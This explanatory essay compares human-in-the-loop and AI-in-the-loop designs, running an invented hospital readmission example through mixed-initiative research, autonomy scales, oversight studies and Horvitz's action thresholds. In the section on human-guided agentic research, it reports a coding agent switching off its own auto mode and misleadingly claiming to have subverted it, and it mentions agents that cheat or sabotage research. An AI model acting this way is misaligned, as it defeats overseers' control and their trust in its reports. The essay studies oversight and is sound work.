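# Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop: who should hold the initiative when an AI proposes analyses

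## What it means to hold the initiative

In mixed-initiative interaction, a person and a computer share a task, and the lead can pass between them as they work. Researchers have studied it since 1970, first in teaching programs and later in planning, robotics and data analysis. It concerns many more people now that AI systems propose analyses, write the code and draw the charts, often from a one-line request. Initiative is the power to make the next move in the shared task. A task contains several kinds of move, and usually the person holds the initiative for some and the computer for others.

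In an invented example, a hospital analyst asks an AI system for the readmission rate, the share of hospital stays after which the patient had to come back. The data cover 1,000 stays, 100 of which have no discharge date. The AI drops those 100, finds 90 readmissions among the other 900, and reports a rate of 10%. Its code runs without error. But at this hospital, a missing discharge date means the patient was transferred to another facility, and 40 of the 100 transfers ended in readmission, so the true rate is 130 of 1,000, or 13%.

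### Six powers

Although the analyst made the request, the AI chose how to handle stays with no discharge date. The request set only the goal, and the AI proposed a treatment, decided on it and executed it. No one in particular was responsible for checking. The code ran, but the mistake was about what a blank field meant, and no test of the code alone would have found it. The analyst could also have stopped the run, but saw no reason to.

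A team can assign these six powers in almost any combination. Suppose the AI proposes dropping the 100 stays and waits for the analyst to decide. An analyst who knows about the transfers refuses, and the answer comes out at 13%. One who does not know may well approve, and the hospital gets the same 10% (a case of over-reliance, if the analyst working alone would have looked into the blanks). Alternatively, the analyst could let the AI decide but send the list of excluded stays to a ward clerk to check, while a simple rule in the software halts any analysis that discards more than one record in twenty. The analyst then sets the goal, the AI proposes, decides and executes, the clerk checks, and the rule can stop the analysis.

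The powers also depend on each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, pointed out that whoever fetches the options can also filter them, even though fetching looks like a humbler job than choosing. If the AI offers the analyst a choice between dropping the undated stays and guessing their dates, the analyst can choose freely, but both treatments are wrong.

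Definitions in the literature tend to use "initiative" for only one or two of these powers. Jiang and Arkin (2015) start from the Oxford dictionary's definition, "the power or opportunity to act or take charge before others do", then list three technical definitions from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues: controlling the flow of a conversation, exercising power to carry out a task, and taking over a conversation by presenting a goal. In the hospital, the analyst has the initiative under the first and third definitions, and the AI has it under the second. Current labels also bundle the powers. "Human-in-the-loop" usually means that the AI runs the process and a person corrects or approves it, while "AI-in-the-loop" usually means that a person runs the process and the AI assists.

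### A tutor that took questions

The first well-known mixed-initiative system was SCHOLAR, a program that taught South American geography. Teaching software of the time usually relied on "frames" of text, questions and expected answers that a teacher wrote in advance. In *AI in CAI* (1970), Jaime Carbonell proposed storing a network of facts and concepts instead. The program could use this network both to generate its own questions and to answer the student's.

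*Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Collins, 1974) includes a transcript in which a high-school student takes the initiative from SCHOLAR for one exchange. SCHOLAR asked for the capital of Chile, and the student replied by asking for some cities in Chile. SCHOLAR listed eight, with Santiago first, and told the student to answer the original question or ask a new one. The student typed "Santiago". By asking for cities, the student had chosen what came next and got help with SCHOLAR's question.

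Collins also measured whether this freedom helped. In each of three experiments, eight students each learned about two countries in a tutorial mode and two in a more rigid mode, which presented a block of facts, quizzed them on it and didn't allow questions. In the first two experiments, students did much better on tests a few days later for the countries they had studied in the tutorial mode. In the third, Collins stopped students from asking questions and added to the rigid mode a second pass over the material, which only the tutorial mode had included before. The gap nearly disappeared. Most of the benefit had come from the review, and being able to ask questions seemed to add only a little. Comparisons across the experiments are tenuous, as Collins acknowledged, because each had only eight students.

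The averages are less useful than what happened in the second experiment, when the experimenters pressed students to ask more questions. Some gained and others lost. Questions that cleared up a point probably helped, but students who went off on their own often missed the most important material. SCHOLAR's network rated the importance of every fact, and its tutorial mode used those ratings to pick topics, so a student who took over the choice of topic lost the benefit of the ratings. The earliest experiments on the subject therefore give a reason to doubt that shifting initiative to the person is good in itself. Whether it helps depends on whether the person or the system has the information needed to choose the next move.

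Requests could also go from the program to a person. Balacheff (2012), in *Did Scholar, the TEL environment of the 70s, involve adaptivity or personnalisation?*, quotes Carbonell on cases where the program could not tell why a student had gone wrong: "The system could also ask for help when complicated diagnoses appear needed." The hospital AI was in much the same position when it found 100 blank dates.

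### Leading the talk and leading the task

Dialogue researchers of the 1980s and 1990s mostly treated initiative as a single thing, the conversational lead, which one speaker holds at a time. In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, Chu-Carroll and Brown argued for separating dialogue initiative, the lead in what the speakers are talking about, from task initiative, the lead in working out what to do. In their example, a student who wants to take a natural language processing course to meet a seminar requirement asks an adviser for the teacher's name. If the adviser simply gives the name, the student keeps the lead. If the adviser objects that the student lacks a prerequisite, the adviser takes the dialogue initiative by calling the plan into question, but doesn't take the task initiative because the objection offers no other plan. The adviser takes the task initiative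 only by also recommending a different course that would meet the requirement.

Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns from dialogues in which a "manager" and a "system" plan the movement of freight trains. In 274 turns, about a quarter, the system led the conversation while the manager led the task. In only four did the manager lead the conversation while the system led the task. The definitions almost guarantee that this second split is rare, because a speaker has to propose an action aloud to lead the task, and making a proposal also means leading the conversation. The labels deserve some caution, because three coders who marked a tenth of the dialogues agreed only moderately on who led the task (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Chu-Carroll and Brown attribute this partly to the lopsided data.

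The hospital AI decided how to do the work while the analyst kept the lead in the conversation, a combination that almost never occurred among those speakers. This was possible because the AI answered the question it was asked and could act without saying anything. On a strict reading of the definition, the AI never had the task initiative, because it didn't state a proposal. The definition was made for conversation, so it misses the AI's most important action, which was deciding how to do the work.

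Silence also gave the analyst no occasion to step in. Chu-Carroll and Brown catalogued the cues that move initiative from one party to the other. Some are plain, such as "Any suggestions?" or a pause at the end of a sentence. Others arise only when the listener checks a proposal against private knowledge, finds it invalid or ambiguous, and steps in. An analyst who knew what the blank dates meant had that kind of knowledge but no proposal to check against it.

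### Control or delegation

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory publicly debated how much of their work people should hand over to software at two conferences on user interfaces in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997) presents their positions. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces where users point at visible objects, see the result within about a tenth of a second and can undo it. Maes favored software agents, which are programs that learn a person's interests and act on them without being asked while the person does something else.

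Shneiderman's best evidence came from data analysis. A display for Maryland's juvenile justice department plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. His group saw odd lines across the display and suspected a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that all of them were drug cases from one county and one day, after a series of police raids. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern that people notice at a glance. A chart that kept the undated stays on the screen would have given the hospital analyst a similar chance to notice something odd.

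Maes answered that people will want to delegate even when the interface is perfect. She would not repair her own car engine however good the controls were, and she would give up control over the details if the job got done well enough. She also argued that the Web was too large and disorderly to lay out on a screen. She held that an agent needs a good interface beside it and that users must be able to bypass the agent, so she denied that the two approaches were rivals.

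Shneiderman and Maes were partly talking about different work, as Maes remarked. He had in mind professionals with well-organised data, while she was thinking of untrained people on the Web. When someone in the audience asked about medical systems and cockpits, she said she had concentrated on applications where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. The hospital analyst is a professional with a table of data, and a wrong readmission rate may do a good deal of harm. In both respects, the analyst's work is closer to what Shneiderman had in mind.

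By the end of the debate, they agreed on a good deal. Maes wanted users to understand what an agent does and never to feel out of control, and Shneiderman said he could have written that slide himself. He conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, accepting that clever algorithms could work out of sight as long as users could still predict what the system would do. His example was saving a file, where the computer makes many choices about disk space that nobody needs to know about. Dropping incomplete records looks just as routine, but in the hospital case it changed the answer by three percentage points. Neither side offered much measurement, and Shneiderman closed by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks. Soon afterwards, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, an essay by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, discussed the dispute and proposed combining the two approaches.

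### Ten levels and four stages

Engineers had meanwhile approached the same problem by asking how much of a task the machine does. Most of them cite a scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous vehicles were out of reach at the time, so Sheridan and Verplank set out the possibilities between manual control and full autonomy in a three-page table. Later authors usually reprint a ten-line summary, which the table below paraphrases, with the question of the undated hospital stays as its example.

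| Level | What the computer does | The 100 undated stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The analyst finds the blanks and deals with them |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The AI sets out every treatment it can find |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The AI offers two: drop the stays or estimate the dates |
| 4 | Suggests one | The AI recommends dropping them |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The AI drops them once the analyst agrees |
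| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The AI drops them in a minute unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The AI drops them and says so |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The AI drops them and says so only in reply to a question |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it sees fit | The AI drops them and judges whether that is worth a mention |
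| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The AI drops them, and the analyst has no say |

The AI in the example worked at level 8, assuming it would have truthfully answered a question about the 100 missing stays. Its report showed 900 as the denominator, and an analyst who remembered that the file held 1,000 stays might have asked. The same AI was at level 1 for the choice of what to measure, because the analyst picked the readmission rate without any help. One session can therefore involve several levels at once. This is consistent with the original table, whose title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Researchers nevertheless applied the levels to whole systems, and Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's surprise that people had taken them "more seriously than were expected".

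A lower level does not guarantee a better answer. At level 5 the analyst may approve the exclusion, and at level 3 both options are wrong. But the level affects whether anyone who knows about the transfers learns of the exclusion before the number goes out, or at all.

Johnson and colleagues also criticized the six functions from which Sheridan and Verplank built their levels: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Only the human could request and only the computer could tell, which built in the assumption that the person begins the exchange and then supervises it. One level described the computer as giving its operator plenty of time to stop an action, yet the list had no function for stopping. It also had no function for checking whether the result is right. That may matter less for an undersea arm, since an operator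 with a camera can often see that the arm has missed the bolt, whereas a wrong percentage looks like any other.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) partly addressed this by asking which part of the work the machine takes over. They distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. They also warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, and can create new coordination work.

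In the hospital, the AI did most of the first stage by reading the file and discarding a tenth of it. It also did the second stage by dividing 90 by 900 to get the rate. Suppose the hospital's managers then use that rate to decide whether to pay for more follow-up visits, and the staff arrange them. People would control the third and fourth stages completely. It would be accurate to say that humans make the decisions, but they would base them on a figure that was already wrong by the end of the second stage.

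The placement depends on what counts as the task. Excluding the 100 stays was itself a small decision, and the AI handled all of it, including the choice and the action. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. They also distinguish two senses of autonomy: being able to do a job without help, and being free to do it without direction. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in the first sense because it can clean a room unaided. The hospital AI could plainly do the arithmetic without help, but the analyst had never considered how much freedom to give it to act without direction.

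Scales for today's AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal without a request for each, descend from this work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role and treats autonomy as a design choice that need not rise with the agent's ability. At the first four levels, the user is in turn an operator who directs every action, a collaborator who shares the planning, a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences, and an approver whom it contacts only in specified risky situations. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has a different five-step scale that names the AI's role instead: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Because "consultant" can therefore refer to either the user or the AI, a product description that uses the word without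 naming its scale doesn't make clear which of them is leading.

For data analysis, *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes an intermediate arrangement in which the software works alone while a person watches the sequence of steps and can halt it, but gives up most other powers. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found that existing analysis tools use only five of the ten classic levels. The hospital analyst typed a request, as an operator would, and then had no part in the exclusion. Making the analyst an approver would have helped only if someone had put missing discharge dates on the list of risky situations.

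## Human-in-the-loop, AI-in-the-loop and the case for expert steering

Many systems called "human-in-the-loop" leave the decisions to a person and use the AI only as support. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) argued in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that such systems need their own name, AI-in-the-loop. They warned that designers who treat the two arrangements as one may judge a system by the wrong criteria.

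Their paper relies on examples and has no experiment. In one example, an AI recommends videos, and a person corrects it when it picks something inappropriate. The AI takes the correction into account and then decides what to show. In the other, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury, and an AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may reply that relieving the patient's acute pain matters more, or may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. The two systems look much alike because both AIs respond to what a person tells them, but only the video AI makes the final decision. The physician decides whether to prescribe the steroids, and could go on treating patients without the AI.

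### Control, bias and evaluation

Natarajan and colleagues are not quite consistent about where bias enters. When they describe each arrangement separately, they trace bias in human-in-the-loop systems largely to the people who advise the AI, and bias in AI-in-the-loop systems mainly to the algorithm and its data. In their closing discussion, they attribute bias in human-in-the-loop systems mostly to historical data and the knowledge that went into the model, and say that AI-in-the-loop systems also suffer from the way people interpret the output. A designer needs to consider the biases of both the people who advise the AI and the people who make decisions with its output.

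The safeguards differ too. An AI that takes advice from people has to estimate how credible they are, since an adversary could give it bad advice, while one that advises people has to be transparent enough for them to judge it.

Researchers usually evaluate human-in-the-loop systems by measuring the AI's own performance, such as its accuracy. For AI-in-the-loop systems, Natarajan and colleagues want to evaluate the whole process, including outcomes such as patients' health. A diagnostic model that is right 95% of the time adds little if the physician already gets the same cases right. Natarajan and colleagues therefore consider it essential to run ablation studies on these systems, removing one component and measuring what changes.

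They also sort tasks from six fields into the two arrangements. The table below paraphrases their entries for three of the fields.

| Field | Human-in-the-loop ("automate") | AI-in-the-loop ("collaborate") |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The AI looks for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in patient data such as MRI scans | The AI generates candidate treatment plans, and the physician selects and adapts one |
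| Logistics | The AI forecasts shipping costs, and a manager can correct it and add context | The AI estimates stock levels and reorder points, and a person decides how to buy |
| Finance | The AI flags suspicious transactions, and people confirm them | The AI supplies market analyses and recommendations, and an adviser decides on the strategy |

The columns are more alike than they look. In both fraud detection and treatment planning, the AI proposes and a person makes the final decision. The physician is also supposed to fit the plan to the patient, but the arrangement doesn't guarantee this.

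Natarajan and colleagues describe the two kinds of problem as nested and don't claim a sharp boundary between them. They say the same field can include narrow, well-defined tasks that suit automation, such as identifying drug interactions, and broader tasks that a person should lead, such as general diagnosis. But a task can look well defined when it isn't, as calculating the hospital's readmission rate did.

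They also say that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, fit human-in-the-loop use more easily. These models can do many tasks with little extra training, which leaves the person to monitor the work or rate a finished text as good or bad. They think the models would need to better understand a user's goals, beliefs and uncertainties to become real collaborators. If so, a team that builds on such a model and wants its analysts to lead will have to design for that.

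### Where the phrase came from

The phrase appeared prominently in October 2022, when Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) announced a conference on the theme. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) describes a "human in the loop" model as one that may occasionally consult a person but essentially doesn't need people. Russ Altman, one of the hosts, said that "the default should be human control" and that autonomous systems should be rare exceptions. Natarajan and colleagues set no such default and base the choice on the task.

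Nineteen days before the Stanford announcement, Noti and Chen (2022) wrote of "AI-in-the-loop human decision making" in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. Three years earlier, Yiling Chen had co-written *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), which proposed a similar "algorithm-in-the-loop" framework for studying the risk scores that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Because a judge makes the decision, Green and Chen argued that researchers should evaluate the judge's decisions and treat the score's accuracy as secondary.

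They tested this on 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score. Their estimates were less accurate than the score itself, and across the experiment the more confident participants tended to do worse. When the score was higher than people would otherwise have estimated, it influenced estimates about Black defendants 25.9% more strongly than estimates about white ones. The model did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race. Evaluating the model alone would not have revealed this difference, because it arose from how people used the score.

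Green and Chen's follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, sets three standards for people who make decisions with an algorithm's help. They should decide more accurately than they would without it, judge its performance and their own well enough to know when to rely on it, and use it without bias. Participants reliably met only the accuracy standard. They were laypeople, so judges and loan officers may behave differently.

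Stanford HAI treats keeping people in charge as a remedy. By contrast, Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, warned of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions bring in algorithms to improve people's decisions and then ask the same people to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

Papers still use "AI-in-the-loop" inconsistently. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) presents a system that uses the AI-in-the-loop model to keep professional planners accountable. But *AI-in-the-Loop* (2023) uses the phrase for nearly the opposite arrangement, in which the AI replaces the user in the main loop and does most of the work.

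Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the word "loop" itself. In a remotely controlled robot, signals travel from the sensors to a controller and instructions travel back, so there is a real loop that a person can join. Most decision-support systems have no such return path. The everyday meaning adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping them informed. Wilson and colleagues find the distinction between automation and collaboration useful but argue it covers only some of the things that matter, which include what people can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in has any effect. "Humanwashing" is their name for using a phrase like "human in the loop" to make a system sound safer than it is.

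### Approving everything unread

An AI may need an analyst's approval for every step it takes. If it makes 40 proposals a day, two of them wrong, and the analyst approves all 40 without reading them, the analyst catches neither error.

This is nominally AI-in-the-loop, since a person makes every decision, but in practice the AI runs the analysis. If software that automatically clicked "approve" replaced the analyst, the results would be exactly the same, including both mistakes.

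Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a "gate" if the process can't produce a result without them, and a "switch" if it runs by default but they can stop or change it. On the ten-level scale, the gate is level 5 and the switch is level 6. Unlike Natarajan and colleagues, Baum and Laux reserve "human-in-the-loop" for the gate. By Baum and Laux's definition, the analyst is in the loop.

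But they argue that a gate alone is not oversight. By their definition, an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. A colleague who has only a veto but reads the proposals could protect the hospital better than an analyst who must approve each one and reads none. They see the same gap between approval and oversight in European law. On its wording, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a perfunctory click could take a decision outside its scope. By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems.

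A person has formal control if they have the right to refuse a proposal, and actual control if the result depends on their knowledge and judgment. A log of 40 approvals out of 40 proposals doesn't show whether the analyst had actual control, because a careful analyst would also approve all 40 if they were all sound. The difference shows only when a proposal is bad, so a team could plant one to see whether the analyst catches it.

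Green and Chen's measure of a risk score's influence suggests how to put a number on this. Let *c* be the average estimate for a defendant from people who don't see the score, *t* the average from people who do, and *r* the score itself. The influence is then

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*).

If people who don't see the score say 30%, the score is 50% and people who see it say 40%, the influence is 10/20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means that people ignore the score, and 1 means that they adopt it. The hospital analyst who approves everything unread would be at 1 for good and bad proposals alike. Someone in control would be near 1 when the AI is right and near 0 when it is wrong. In all but one case, participants in Green and Chen's follow-up relied on the score to the same degree however well it performed.

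An AI can thus gain a good deal of control without formal power. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) models how far an algorithm can steer a person's decisions through recommendations alone. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists over-reliance as a risk of AI-in-the-loop systems and incorrect actions by the AI as a risk of human-in-the-loop systems. The hospital now has both risks, because the analyst relies on the AI too much and lets its incorrect actions through.

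Formal control still affects who takes the blame. The analyst's name is on all 40 approvals, even though the analyst's only part in the two mistakes was clicking to approve them. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), discussing military decisions, also concludes that a human in the loop stops being a safeguard once that person feels unable to challenge the AI's suggestion. It recommends giving the role to someone with domain knowledge, training and support. Much of the case for expert steering depends on the hope that such a person will exercise control instead of approving suggestions without scrutiny.

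### Four premises

An expert steers an AI's analysis by changing its goal, constraints, plan or steps while it is still possible to do so. The argument that this makes the results more reliable needs four premises:

1. The expert knows goals and context that the AI lacks.
2. The expert can tell good proposals from bad ones at a bearable cost.
3. The expert's interventions come early enough to change the result.
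4. Seeing the AI's proposal does not spoil the expert's judgement.

The hospital's transfers are a clear case of missing context. *Decision-aid or Controller?* notes more generally that people may have private information that an algorithm doesn't. But the hospital could have written down that a blank discharge date means a transfer, or the AI could have asked. Either would have removed the expert's advantage on this point. The premise therefore depends on how much of experts' knowledge is still missing from the AI's instructions and data, and how much of it they could put into words.

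An expert who knows the context may still miss the mistake. Reading a list of excluded stays might take an analyst two minutes, while repeating the analysis from scratch might take two days. The case for expert steering is much stronger if the quick check is enough. Green and Chen's results give some reason for doubt, although their participants were not experts. *AI for Auto-Research*, a May 2026 survey of AI research tools, calls collaboration under human governance the most credible way to use them, partly because more automation can hide failures. Hidden failures are a good reason to involve an expert, but they are also harder for the expert to find.

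Whether a correction comes in time depends on the system's design as well as on the expert. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance. Someone who reviews a system's logs once a week can change only its later decisions. In the hospital, a correction was useful until the managers acted on the 10% figure.

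The premise about unspoiled judgement is in some tension with the need to check proposals, since an expert can't check a proposal without seeing it. Baum and Laux distinguish judgements that a person could have reached without the system from judgements that depend on how the system represents the problem. In one of their examples, a clinician overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care gradually comes to see danger much as the system represents it. The clinician can still overrule an alert but is less able to notice what the system misses. Experiments have examined whether it helps to form an opinion before seeing the AI's (see "Over-reliance and who proposes first").

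Each premise may hold in only some cases, and the shortfalls multiply. Suppose an AI makes 100 choices in an analysis and gets ten wrong, and the expert knows enough to correct eight of the ten. If each of the other three premises holds in four-fifths of the cases left by the one before, the expert fixes about four mistakes. The expert may also overrule sound choices. If the expert replaces five of the 90 good choices with worse ones, the analysis ends up with eleven mistakes, one more than the AI made alone.

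All four premises are largely empirical, and whether they hold may differ between an economist checking a regression and a nurse checking a chart. Two parts of them also involve value judgements. How much checking is "bearable" depends on how bad a mistake would be. And the hospital should have a say over its goals partly because it knows them better than the AI does, but also because it is entitled to decide which rate it wants, even if it chooses badly. Altman's default of human control seems to rest partly on this kind of entitlement, since he also said that people should not have "agency taken away". On that view, people should sometimes stay in charge even if the results are less accurate.

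### Research with and without a destination

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, posted in June 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, makes the case for expert steering. It describes a hypothetical safety researcher who sends off a swarm of AI agents and gets their results a week later. The researcher then has to work out which decisions the agents made, which paths they ignored and whether they cheated. The proposed research would study how people can interpret and guide such work when agents lack research taste, tacit knowledge or competence, or may even sabotage it.

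Its author is confident that people have something to contribute, but much less confident that they can already tell good work from bad, and says that people apparently can't now interpret and guide what agents do. During a safety experiment, the coding agent Claude Code told the author it had succeeded in subverting auto mode, one of its own settings. The author grew suspicious only after asking for refinements, then searched the conversation and found that the agent had simply switched auto mode off. The author also admits to a habit of accepting one of the agent's suggested next steps instead of typing a new one, and suggests moving the free-text box to the top of the list. The agenda therefore treats the premises about checking and unspoiled judgement as problems to solve.

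It distinguishes these problems from those of scalable oversight, research in which weaker AI models help supervise stronger ones. It describes people as "outmatched" in scalable oversight and "blindfolded" here. A better interface can help people who lack information, but it does less for people who couldn't judge the work even with full information.

The agenda mainly distinguishes research towards a known destination from research in a direction. A destination is an end state the researcher can describe beforehand, such as working code or a finished report, so a person can check the output against the request. In direction-focused research, a person follows a hunch without knowing where it leads, and the agents' route matters as much as their output. There is no fixed test of whether the work is off course, and a promising route may need to go backwards first. The person has to compare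 lines of work and decide which to drop. An early mistake can invalidate everything that branches off from it, and by then the mistake is hard to trace.

The hospital's 10% figure shows that a request can seem to have a clear goal without providing a usable test of whether it has been met. The agenda counts analysis reports among tasks with well-defined goals, and the AI did deliver a percentage, as asked. Suppose the analyst asks why readmissions have risen, and agents investigate staffing, patients' ages and weekend discharges. If they drop the undated stays at the start, all three investigations will contain the same mistake, and their findings may agree because of it.

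Early intervention is therefore more useful in open-ended research, where it can save whole branches of work. But experts also find it harder there to tell a good proposal from a bad one, because they have no test to run.

### Objections to the agenda

Agents may acquire taste, which may leave experts little to add. The author replies that people would still want to stay involved, because researchers approach problems differently and even the best may drift from the original goal when they work alone for a long time. Nobody would hire a human researcher and then leave them for months without checks or guidance. A commenter is not persuaded and asks why faithful agents with good taste would need special tools. The commenter adds that departing from the goal because something else matters more can be the whole point of research.

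The author conceded that the argument is weaker if agents are as capable and well aligned as a person, but didn't expect that soon and saw no current way to tell when it had happened. This is a fair reply about trust, but the comparison with a new hire supports less than the author wants. Employers often have other researchers check on a researcher, and by the same reasoning other agents might check on an agent.

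People also slow the work down, so laboratories that remove them could outpace those that don't. The author accepts that this may happen but believes human guidance will produce better results than letting small deviations compound. That prediction depends on how often people catch such deviations and how much is lost to the delay, and the agenda includes no measurements of either.

Another worry in the comments is that the agenda focuses on the failures of current models, and tools built around them tend to go out of date quickly. The author answered that the aim is to find "the principles of good cockpit design", and that building the best cockpit is a separate job. Even if agents build the interfaces themselves, they will need to know which designs help people. The reply is most convincing for findings about human attention. The agenda's reading list includes Parasuraman, Sheridan and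 Wickens's 2000 work on stages of automation and a 1999 study of people failing to notice unexpected events in plain view. Findings about particular agents' mistakes will probably not last as long.

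## When an assistant should act, ask or wait

The hospital AI could have asked what a blank discharge date meant. But an analyst who was asked about every odd field would soon stop reading the questions, so an assistant needs a way to tell which ones are worth an interruption. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposes that the assistant choose whichever of acting, asking or waiting has the highest expected value for the user. Horvitz meant this to combine the two sides of the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, and he applied it in LookOut, a program that read email and offered to schedule meetings.

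### A program that offered to schedule meetings

LookOut ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. Each time the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, and asked whether the user wanted help if it was medium. If the probability was high, LookOut looked for a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit and save.

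In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for replies such as "yeah" or "go away". If the user was too busy to answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz wanted it to seem like a courteous butler.

His paper opens with twelve principles. One sets the precondition that the automation has to be more useful than what users could do by hand. Four concern the decision to step in. The system should allow for its uncertainty about the user's goals, consider where the user's attention is, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask when a question would settle an important doubt without bothering the user too much.

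Another four principles limit the damage from a wrong guess. Users should be able to start or stop the service easily and to correct or finish its work, mistaken offers should be easy to ignore, and the system should attempt less when it is uncertain. For example, when LookOut could not find a particular day and time in a message, it showed the most relevant week of the calendar and left the appointment to the user. The remaining three principles (polite behavior, a memory of recent exchanges and continued learning) matter most to people who use the system regularly.

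The AI would have helped the hospital by attempting less. It could have reported 90 readmissions among the 900 stays with discharge dates and left the other 100 stays unresolved. That would have spared the analyst a wrong rate for the whole hospital, though it would have left the analyst without a hospital-wide rate.

### The action threshold

The decision between acting and waiting has four possible outcomes, because the user either has the goal (*G*) or doesn't, and the system either acts (*A*) or doesn't. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence in the message, the expected utilities are

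acting: *p* · *u*(A, G) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(A, not G)

waiting: *p* · *u*(not A, G) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(not A, not G).

Acting and waiting are equally good when

*p* · [*u*(A, G) − *u*(not A, G)] = (1 − *p*) · [*u*(not A, not G) − *u*(A, not G)].

On the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants help, multiplied by the chance that they do. On the right is the harm of acting when they don't, multiplied by the chance that they don't. Solving for *p* gives the action threshold, which Horvitz writes as *p*\*:

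*p*\* = [*u*(not A, not G) − *u*(A, not G)] / {[*u*(not A, not G) − *u*(A, not G)] + [*u*(A, G) − *u*(not A, G)]}.

The system should act when the probability that the user wants help is above a threshold, and wait when it is below. The threshold is the harm of unwanted help divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of wanted help.

Horvitz's graphs have no numbers, so the values below are invented. They also cover asking the user, a third option that he adds in the same way.

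| | The user wants to schedule | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0.3 |
| LookOut asks | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| LookOut waits | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Unwanted help does 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 of harm, and wanted help brings 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 of benefit. If LookOut can't ask, it should act when the probability that the user wants help exceeds 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.45. At 46%, it should open the calendar even though the user probably doesn't want it, because missing a chance to help does slightly more harm than opening a needless window.

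Asking is less annoying than making an unwanted appointment but slower than making a wanted one. Comparing asking with waiting gives a threshold of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45) = 0.25, and comparing acting with asking gives 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.70. LookOut should now wait below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.70, and act above 0.70. At a probability of 0.6, asking is worth 0.77, acting 0.72 and waiting 0.56, so LookOut should ask, whereas without that option it should act.

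### Concentration, hurry and timing

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window bothers people more when they are concentrating on another task. If its utility falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold between acting and waiting rises from 0.45 to 0.54. An unwanted question also bothers them more, and if its utility falls from 0.65 to 0.5, LookOut shouldn't ask until the probability reaches 0.40. A bigger screen lowers the threshold for acting, because an unwanted window covers less of what the user is looking at.

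In Horvitz's account, hurry also lowers the act-or-wait threshold, because a rushed user suffers more when wanted help doesn't come. If the utility of waiting when the user wants help falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.38. But people in a hurry are often concentrating as well, which raises the threshold. With both changes it is 0.47, almost where it began.

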